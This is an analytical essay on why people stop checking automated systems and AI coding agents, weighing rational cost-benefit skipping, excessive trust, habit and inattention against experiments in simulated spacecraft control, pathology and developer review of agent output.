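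Skitka's report also describes an earlier experiment with 80 students, apparently the one that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. It provides unusual evidence about trust because the students estimated the aid's reliability after using it. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, but it announced 94%. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed only 0.18 of the same events. Since the students underestimated the aid on average, too much trust in it can hardly explain why they neglected their gauges.

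The average estimate may hide a few students who trusted the aid too much, and students gave their estimates at the end of the session, after seeing some of the aid's failures. The relation between individual estimates and errors doesn't establish whether excessive trust caused the errors. In Skitka's table, students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, as the trust explanation predicts, but her text describes the opposite relation. Even if the table is right, students who noticed the aid's mistakes would both avoid errors and estimate a higher error rate for the aid.

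Rational skipping explains the missed events better. The students took part for course credit, so they probably lost little more than some pride when they made an error. Students without an aid had the same small stake and still watched the gauges, but they had to find all 100 events themselves. The aid announced 94 of them, so students who had it usually learned nothing from looking at the gauges that they wouldn't soon have learned anyway. They had good reason to look less even if they estimated the aid's reliability correctly.

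Saving effort is a weaker explanation for why students followed wrong instructions. An unannounced red gauge stayed red for only 10 seconds, so catching every one would have required about 400 looks over the eight flights, or 67 for each of the six unannounced events. Catching the wrong instructions required a look only when the aid gave an instruction, or about 100 looks, 17 for each wrong instruction. A person trying to save effort should therefore have given up checking for unannounced events before giving up checking instructions. Yet students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions and missed an average of only 2.44 of the six unannounced events. Some of the difference may arise because people can notice a red gauge without looking for it. But the difference also suggests that being told to act itself makes people more likely to act, as research on messages worded as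 commands had indicated.

One kind of training did reduce these commission errors. In the experiment with 144 students, Skitka told a third group that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, described omission and commission errors, and explained how to avoid them. These crews followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, about a third fewer than crews with the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The training did not change the effort of checking or the penalty for an error. It may have lowered students' trust in the aid's instructions or taught them to notice when they were about to follow one without checking.

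## Why checking declines after repeated success

People who check every output of a new system often check fewer after a long run of correct ones. They may have lowered their estimate of the error rate as the evidence warrants, or they may have come to trust the system more than the evidence warrants. Accepting outputs may also have become a habit, so they no longer decide each time whether to check. All three processes produce the same decline, and more than one can affect the same person.

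### How correct learning leads a person to stop

Suppose the clerk gets a new system, and her check now finds every error. It still costs $1 and averts a $50 loss, so it is worth making only if the error rate is above 2%. She knows nothing about the system and treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, an assumption statisticians call a uniform prior. At the start, she therefore expects an error rate of 50%. After *n* outputs without an error, the laws of probability give an expected error rate of

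1/(*n* + 2)

After 10 faultless outputs, she estimates an 8.3% chance that the next one is wrong, and a check gains her $4.17 on average. After 48, the chance is exactly 2%, and the average gain equals the cost of checking. After 49, the chance is just below 2%, so she should stop checking if she cares only about the next output. Her estimate is the best she can make from her evidence, so she has not misjudged anything.

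She stops suddenly only because all her outputs are alike. If some mattered more than others, she would drop the least valuable checks first, and her checking would decline gradually. How long she keeps checking also depends on the error rate she initially expects. If she had expected one error in 20, and had given that guess as much weight as 20 observations, she would have stopped after 31 faultless outputs. If she had expected an error rate below 2%, she would never have checked.

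### What she cannot learn after she stops

The clerk's estimate is an average over many possible error rates. After 49 faultless outputs, there is still a 36% chance that the true rate is above 2%, and an 8% chance that it is above 5%. At 5%, skipping a check costs her $1.50 more on average than doing it. If she stops checking and nobody reports the errors, she won't learn that the rate is that high.

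If she expects hundreds more outputs, further checks would be worth making for what they reveal about the error rate, as the earlier trial checks were. The next check has an expected net cost of two cents, while knowing the true error rate would save her about $0.35 on every later output.

The error rate can also change when the system's maker updates it or when the clerk starts using it for a different kind of task. If an update raises the rate to 6%, her 49 good results no longer reflect the system's accuracy. She could check a random one in 20 outputs, at an average cost of $0.05 per output, but at a 6% error rate she would get through about 330 outputs on average before finding an error. It would be better to check everything for a while after each update she hears about.

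People who count unchecked outputs as successes trust the system more than the evidence supports, and they also react slowly to errors. Suppose the clerk counts 950 unchecked outputs as correct, and then a customer reports an error. Her estimate of the error rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%, so she continues without checking. If she had counted only the outputs she checked, her estimate would have risen to 3.8%, and she would have checked another 49 faultless outputs before stopping again.

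The unchecked outputs do provide some evidence if errors tend to be discovered. If customers report half of all errors, 950 outputs without a complaint provide about as much evidence as 475 faultless checks. Her mistake is serious only when most errors go undiscovered.

### A supervisor who may never know

Even someone who keeps careful count can fail to learn if she sees only some of the results. *Is your machine better than you?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2022) models this situation with a doctor who sees a machine's recommendation for each patient, forms her own judgement, and decides whether to order a biopsy. Only the biopsy reveals whether the machine was right, so she learns nothing about the machine from a patient who doesn't get one. She tries to make the best decision for each patient, so she never orders a biopsy just to test the machine.

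Suppose a good machine is right about 90% of the patients who need a biopsy and 90% of those who don't, while a bad machine is right about 70% of each group. The doctor's machine is good, but she doesn't know that. Of 1,000 patients, 200 need a biopsy. If she follows the machine, she orders 180 necessary biopsies and 80 unnecessary ones.

Each needed biopsy multiplies the odds that the machine is good by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, but each unneeded one divides them by 3. The 80 unneeded biopsies therefore outweigh the 180 needed ones, and the doctor loses confidence in a good machine. She never sees evidence that it was right about the 720 patients it spared a biopsy. Once she returns to her own judgement, she sometimes orders a biopsy against the machine's advice, often finds that the machine was right, and regains confidence in it.

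De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle can continue forever. In this example, their formulas imply that it does if fewer than about 33% of patients need a biopsy. If more than about 65% need one and the machine is worse than the doctor, her belief about the machine eventually settles, but she may become permanently confident in it, because most of the biopsies it recommends turn out to be needed simply because most patients need one.

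The doctor in the model changes her belief only when she sees a result, although a statistician in her position could learn more by noting how often the machine recommends a biopsy. The comparison with skipped checks is also an analogy, because the doctor learns nothing when she doesn't act, whereas the clerk does act but skips the check that would teach her something. The model more closely fits a recruiter who rejects applicants on a system's advice, since she never discovers which of them would have done the job well.

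### Testing people after a run of successes

Unlike someone who has correctly learned how reliable the system is, a person who skips checks out of habit may not start checking again when she has more to lose or hears that the system has changed. Something may have to interrupt her routine first.

Researchers can see how far checking has fallen by letting a system work perfectly for a while and then making it fail. Wickens and colleagues did this in 2015 with a simulated process-control task. After several correct diagnoses, an aid gave either a wrong one or none. Losing the aid made people slower and somewhat less accurate, while wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more. With no advice to accept, people had to look at the data. But the result fits correct learning, excessive trust and habit equally well, because all three lead people to accept advice after a series of successes.

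A much larger test involved an AI coding agent, a program that writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. Many agents ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's agent. Partway through each session, the testers saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission request. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

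Correct learning from repeated success would reduce checking somewhat. If a tester starts with a uniform prior, seeing 50 harmless requests lowers the expected share of dangerous ones to 1.9%. If reading a command takes three seconds of a $30-an-hour tester's time, or 2.5 cents, it is worth reading if a mistake would cost the tester more than about $1.30. A developer who could lose a database should therefore still read it. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they may have had less than $1.30 to lose.

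About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so a long run of harmless requests can explain only a small part of the failures. Many testers may have arrived with the habit of approving requests, failed to recognise the danger or seen little reason to care. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous request appeared. If it didn't, testers who had already approved 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. The company published these results to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automatic check.

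### How experienced users oversee AI agents

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because if 97% of requests are acceptable, a user who reads every one carefully will also approve 97%.

However, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. If they trusted the agent too much, or approved whatever appeared on the screen, they should rarely reject plans either. They may read plans more closely because a bad plan is more common than a dangerous command and wastes more of their time. Some rejections probably don't involve an error, because a user may see the plan and realise she wants something else.

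An earlier Anthropic study compared users with different amounts of experience. New users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users did this more often, but they also interrupted the agent more. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, reports that people with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%.

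Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision, from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would be a sensible response to learning that most actions are harmless, and a habit of accepting everything would not easily explain it. But the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors people miss. Experienced users may interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, and people who were unhappy with the agent may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

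Knowing about past failures doesn't seem to make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

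This doesn't fit well with the idea that people skip checks because they think agents are safe. Still, a developer may know that agents have leaked passwords and believe that hers won't. Developers were also somewhat selective. 21% often approved access to passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and outside tools. Each developer took the survey only once, so it can't show whether anyone's checking had declined.

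The survey also gives a hint that habit plays a part. Developers rated how independently they let agents work on 11 kinds of task, from writing documentation to security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between kinds of task only 2.1%. People who weighed each check carefully would presumably give agents less freedom with security than with documentation, but a developer's general way of working seems to have mattered more than the kind of task. Most of the variation remains unexplained, and some of it may come from developers judging the same task differently.

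### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined how the same people's reviews changed over time on GitHub, a website where developers share code and review each other's proposed changes. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 changes proposed by AI agents. The data cover 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. The table compares the first and last tenth of each person's reviews.

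| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for revisions | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The proposed changes did not get smaller over time. Reviewers did not become more lenient in general either, because the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

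Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than correct learning does. They argue that reviewers who had correctly learned the agents' code was good would approve more of it but inspect it just as closely. That doesn't follow, because reviewers who learn correctly should inspect less as errors become rarer.

The number of comments is also a poor measure of how carefully reviewers check, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to write about, however hard she looks. This may be why the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Even in the last tenth, more than half of reviews ended without approval, so reviewers don't seem to have been approving automatically.

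The agents' makers updated them during those seven months, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the code improved. If it did, higher approval was reasonable. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. If a growing share of approved changes later proved defective, that would suggest reviewers had reduced their checking too much.

### What users say about their own lapses

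In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, including students and working professionals. They asked participants to recall times when they had accepted an output without evaluating it carefully, and to explain why. Participants mentioned low stakes, lack of time, lack of interest in the task and confidence in the AI. One had checked the system's work at first but later stopped, saying, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

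Rational skipping would predict low stakes and lack of time as reasons for not checking. One participant knew they were accepting work without examining it, and called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Confidence after a run of good results could come from correct learning or from excessive trust, and we can't tell which from the interviews because nobody measured how good the systems were. Another participant said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly", which sounds more like habit or limited attention than a decision. Because the interviewers asked specifically about lapses, the answers describe why lapses happen but not how common they are.

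Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment with 36 people who used an agent to complete six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, passed the supplied tests despite a hidden defect in another, and visibly failed the tests in a third. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. They fixed 12 of 24 when the hidden defect came straight after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

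Rational updating can't easily explain why participants became less careful so quickly. With a uniform prior on the error rate, one failure raises the expected rate to 67%, and one correct output then lowers it only to 50%. A participant who expected half of the agent's work to be wrong should have kept checking it closely. If the result is real, the failure probably interrupted a routine that people soon resumed.

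But only six people had a correct task in between, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. Before that round's visible failure, participants had fixed 39% of the hidden defects they met. If the effect of the failure had just worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, but it dropped to 9%. In the spacecraft experiment, by contrast, students who saw an early failure checked more for the rest of the session.

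Learning about their own missed errors may have affected participants for longer. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had performed, and in the second round they fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%. Practice may account for some of the improvement. But one participant, who had felt sure of all three solutions, learned that one had failed and checked more thoroughly from then on. At work, people who accept a wrong output often aren't told that it was wrong.

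## Errors made by people who did check

Some people look at evidence that contradicts an automated system and follow the system anyway. They didn't simply skip the check, and excessive trust isn't an obvious explanation either, since someone who felt sure of the system would have had little reason to look. These people may have looked at the evidence without taking it in, taken it in and still believed the system, or settled on an answer partway between the system's and their own.

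### Looking in the right place

In *Effects of Display Superimposition on Monitoring of Automation* (1997), Duley, Westerman and colleagues placed an automated display on top of a task that participants did by hand, so anyone working on the manual task had both in view. Participants still missed automation failures, which suggests that looking elsewhere is not the only cause.

This counts against the idea that people miss failures only because they don't turn their eyes to the display. Effort could still matter, because reading a gauge while steering takes concentration even when the gauge is in plain view, and people avoid mental effort as well as physical effort.

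Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 experiment with air traffic controllers fits the simpler account better. The controllers had an aid that warned them when aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. Those who missed one of these conflicts had looked at the radar less. But looking less may not have caused the miss, because a controller who notices two aircraft converging will naturally keep looking at them.

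*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tailplane. When an aid identified the wrong kind of icing, pilots did worse than they did without an aid, mainly because they followed it despite contrary cues in the aircraft's motion. They could feel the motion with almost no effort, although interpreting it took more. An aid that also recommended a response did more harm when it was wrong than one that only named the problem.

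### Complete checks that missed the error

Manzey and colleagues report two experiments with the simulated spacecraft life-support system. The larger one is the experiment with 88 students that Reichenbach and colleagues also describe. In the other, 42 students diagnosed faults with an aid and 14 without one. After about 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the screen showed enough information for a trained person to do so.

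The software recorded which readings each student opened before ordering a repair. A check counted as complete if the student had opened all the readings needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong.

| | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students with an aid | 42 | 88 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 18 | 11 |
| After an incomplete check | 7 | 6 |
| After a complete check | 11 | 5 |

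Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 errors followed a complete check. Complete checks may still have helped, because most students may have made them. If 75 of the 88 students in the larger experiment checked completely, for example, the 5 errors among them would be a rate of 7%, compared with 46% for the 6 errors among the other 13. In the smaller experiment, however, students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened significantly less of the necessary information than those who rejected it.

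While the aid was right, the students who would later reject its wrong diagnosis and those who would follow it spent about the same time on each reading. When it was wrong, the students who rejected its diagnosis slowed down, and those who followed it kept their usual pace. The extra time probably didn't cause anyone to notice that the readings contradicted the aid, since noticing this would also slow people down. But the other group's lack of hesitation suggests that they missed the contradiction, because a student who saw it and then decided to believe the aid would probably have paused.

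Manzey and colleagues therefore suspected that these students had looked without taking in what they saw. They compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something they are looking directly at. They also cite a 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which pilots looked at the indicator showing their flight management system's mode but still made errors about the mode.

In the larger experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had looked at and what it had shown. Of the five students who had followed the aid after a complete check, four could not correctly recall the information. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it had been much lower. Among the 77 students who had rejected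 the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

A student who has just discovered an error has a good reason to remember the reading that revealed it, so poor recall could be a result of missing the contradiction as well as a sign of why a student missed it. Also, only five people made this kind of error in the larger experiment, and nobody tested the recall of the 11 who made it in the smaller one.

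### Seeing a contradiction and believing the system

In the larger experiment, only one of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis knew what the contradictory readings were, and he couldn't give a clear reason for his decision. His case seems the plainest example of excessive trust, but believing a machine over one's own reading can be reasonable.

Students who worked without an aid diagnosed about 91% of faults correctly. Suppose an equally accurate student diagnoses 1,000 cases herself and compares her answers with those of an aid that is wrong in 50 of them. She will diagnose about 45 of those 50 correctly. She will also misdiagnose about 86 of the other 950, which the aid got right. So she will be wrong in about two-thirds of her disagreements with the aid.

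When the student disagrees with the aid, she has good reason to doubt herself, but she can look again before deciding. A second look takes a few seconds and could reveal whether she or the aid is wrong. The students who caught the error slowed down at this point, as people would if they took both possibilities seriously. Confirming a diagnosis is also easier than making one, so a real student would probably contradict a correct aid less often than the student in this example.

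### Remembering evidence that was not there

In simulated flights that Mosier and colleagues reported in 1998, the automation gave professional pilots a false warning of an engine fire. Some pilots who acted on it later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there.

A pilot's false memory doesn't show whether he looked at the engine gauges. He may have looked and seen what he expected, or he may not have looked and later remembered readings that fit his decision to shut down the engine. The spacecraft experiment is more informative because the software recorded that the students had opened the readings they misremembered.

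In both cases, the false memories favoured the automation. Someone who paid too little attention should often have no memory of a reading, or remember it wrongly in either direction. But the three students who misremembered the nitrogen flow all recalled the value that the aid's diagnosis implied. Perhaps the diagnosis led them to expect that value, so they saw it, much as the officers of the Royal Majesty may have seen only a position where the screen also displayed "DR". Or they may have realised during questioning that they didn't know the value and guessed it from the diagnosis, which would have been a sensible basis.

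False memories could also make people overrate their own checks. A pilot who falsely remembers confirming a fire with two other instruments will think he checked thoroughly and have no reason to check differently next time.

### Correct judgements that changed after AI advice

People can also reach a wrong answer by combining a correct judgement with incorrect advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Each person judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged them again with a real AI system's estimate on the screen. The system was highly accurate on about half the images.

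The study measures automation bias with a yes-or-no test. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so a judgement counts as correct if it falls on the same side of 25% as the true value. Automation bias occurs when a person's unaided estimate is on the correct side, the AI's is on the wrong side, and the person then switches to the AI's side. Anchoring is how far a person's estimate moves towards the AI's number, whether or not it crosses 25%.

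In 67 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, people switched to the AI's side of the threshold. They corrected an error in 29 cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful changes as an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is a share of all 560 judgements, including those where people were wrong from the start or the AI was right. For example, if people had been right without the AI in 450 cases, they would have abandoned 8% of their correct judgements. If the AI had been wrong in 150 of those 450 cases, they would have followed it in 25% of the cases where it could mislead them.

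To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues estimated how much weight people's final answers gave to their own earlier estimate and to the AI's. The weights were 0.55 and 0.44. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20% for an image whose true value is 18%, and the AI then says 40%. Ignoring a small constant, the predicted final answer is

0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40 = 28.6

The pathologist has moved less than halfway to the AI's number but has crossed the 25% line, so the study counts this as automation bias, even though the pathologist did not accept the AI's answer without thinking. Giving some weight to a second opinion is usually sensible, and Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that giving it about half the weight is rational if the advice is independent and well intentioned. When people had no time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points alone to 11.7 with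 the AI. Giving weight to the AI's advice can therefore improve estimates overall and still overturn some correct answers.

It is also unclear how many of these changes the AI caused, because nobody judged the images a second time without it. People often give a slightly different answer when they repeat an estimate, so a pathologist who says 24% in March might say 27% in April without any advice.

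The lack of this comparison also affects the measure of anchoring. Suppose the true value is 40%, a pathologist first says 20%, and the AI says 42%. If the pathologist looks more carefully the second time and says 35%, it will seem that the AI caused the change, even if the pathologist ignored the AI. Better evidence comes from cases where the AI was further from the truth than the person's first estimate. The AI's weight was 0.30 in those cases, compared with 0.74 when the AI was closer. People apparently resisted bad advice, but not completely, though some of the gap may come from the same improvement on a second look.

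Half of the judgements had a 10-second countdown. Harmful changes were equally common with and without it, at 19 out of 280 in each case. The average error in these changes was larger with the countdown (27.8 percentage points against 19.4), which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as more severe automation bias. But individual errors varied so much that chance could easily produce a difference of that size between two sets of 19.

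There is better evidence that people relied on the AI more when they were short of time. On a scale from 0 for ignoring its estimate to 1 for adopting it, their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (*p* = 0.017). The scale is flawed because it counts any change as reliance, even a move away from the AI's estimate. Someone who goes from 20% to 10% after the AI estimates 40% scores 0.25. The statistical weights don't have this flaw, and the AI's weight also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48.

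Relying more on the AI under time pressure can be rational. People working alone were less accurate when they had only 10 seconds, while the AI's estimate was the same in both conditions. A person who knows her own judgement has become worse should give more weight to advice that is as good as before. More experienced people relied on the AI less, which would also be rational if their own estimates were better.

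The order in which people see the image and the advice may also matter. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in a paper also titled *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that an aid reduced the harm from time pressure only if its advice came after people had made their own assessment. In the pathology study, people assessed each image on their own and saw it again weeks later, alongside the AI's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues did not record how closely anyone examined the image the second time, so some of the 38 harmful changes may have come from people skipping the check.

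### Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional explanation

Parasuraman and Manzey proposed in their 2010 review that a shift in attention underlies both complacency and most automation bias. In their account, the process begins with a tendency to monitor too little, which is stronger when the system is very reliable, the person has a favourable attitude to technology, or the workload is heavy.

This tendency affects what people attend to. They may look less at the raw data, as the controllers did with the radar, or look at it but think about it less, as some of the spacecraft students apparently did. Either way, they know less than they should about what the system is doing. This does no harm while the automation works, and it leaves them more attention for other tasks.

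The tendency grows stronger when it causes no harm. Manzey and colleagues compare this to "learned carelessness", in which people make less effort, suffer no bad consequences and so make less effort still. When the automation finally fails, people who aren't attending to the data miss the problem or follow the wrong advice. If they discover their error, the tendency weakens, which would explain why students who saw an early failure in the spacecraft experiment checked more afterwards.

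Inattention can explain why people look without noticing an error, which skipped checks alone cannot. It is less successful as an alternative to excessive trust and rational skipping, because either can cause the inattention. People may pay less attention because they think the system is more reliable than it is, or because they have correctly judged that their other work needs their attention more.

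Rational skipping of verification also does not account well for people who notice the contrary evidence. The student who knew that the readings contradicted the aid had attended to them, and a pathologist who moves partway towards an AI's estimate may have studied the image carefully. In a related study, *Automated Decision Aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2023) used a computational model of air traffic control decisions to examine whether people treat an aid's advice as evidence to weigh against their own or let it trigger their response more directly, possibly before they have weighed the evidence. Participants made more errors with an incorrect aid than with no aid, but either process could produce that result.

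### Can a shallow look be a rational check?

The clerk's $0.05 glance was worth making even though it found only a fifth of the errors. If she glances at 1,000 outputs that contain 20 errors, she will miss 16 of them despite checking every output. Missing an error after a check is therefore not evidence against rational skipping if she skipped a more careful look.

Some of the spacecraft students' behaviour fits this idea. Over time, they opened less of the information that was useful but not necessary, while still opening most of what was necessary. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most laborious ones. Students who later missed the error had spent about as long on each reading as those who later caught it, so both groups may have been making the same quick comparison and noticing a contradiction only some of the time. It is efficient to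 check quickly and slow down only when something seems wrong.

But it made little sense for the students to open the displays and not take in what they showed. Suppose a student needed 12 seconds to open and read three displays, the aid was wrong one time in 20, and her check would catch 60% of its errors. A wrong repair order meant at least another 60 seconds of controlling the system by hand, so the check saved her 0.05 × 0.6 × 60 = 1.8 seconds on average. Opening the displays was therefore worthwhile only if she had reasons to find errors besides saving time, and in that case she should have made sure she took in what she opened, since she had already used most of the 12 seconds.

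Opening a display without reading it properly makes sense if the person benefits from being seen to open it. The experimenters had told students to check every diagnosis, and opening the displays made a student look obedient whether or not they thought about the contents. An employee whose manager reviews a log of opened documents has the same incentive. An apparent failure of attention could therefore be rational skipping by someone who also has to look careful.

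A person who does this on purpose knows that her check is unlikely to find an error, but the students who reported a normal nitrogen flow may not have known that about theirs. If they believed they had checked properly, they misjudged their own checking, and possibly the aid too. In the rule *e* × *d* × *L* > *c*, the mistake about checking is a wrong estimate of *d*, the chance that the check finds an error.

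This mistake can make people check both too often and too superficially. Suppose a check costs the clerk $0.50, and she thinks it finds 80% of errors when her inattention means it finds only 20%. At an error rate of 2% and a loss of $50 per error, she expects the check to save her $0.80, but it saves only $0.20. She would do better to skip it. If another $0.10 of concentration would raise the detection rate to 80%, checking properly would be better still. Telling her the system's true error rate wouldn't help, because she already knows it.

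Experimenters could separate these possibilities by paying students for each wrong diagnosis they catch and asking them after each check how sure they are that the readings agree with the aid. If students who checked superficially and said they were unsure catch more errors when paid, they were probably saving effort. If students instead remain confident and still miss readings they could easily interpret without an aid, neither excessive trust in the system nor rational skipping is enough to explain the error. The spacecraft experiment suggests this third cause exists, but the direct evidence is the faulty recall of four students.
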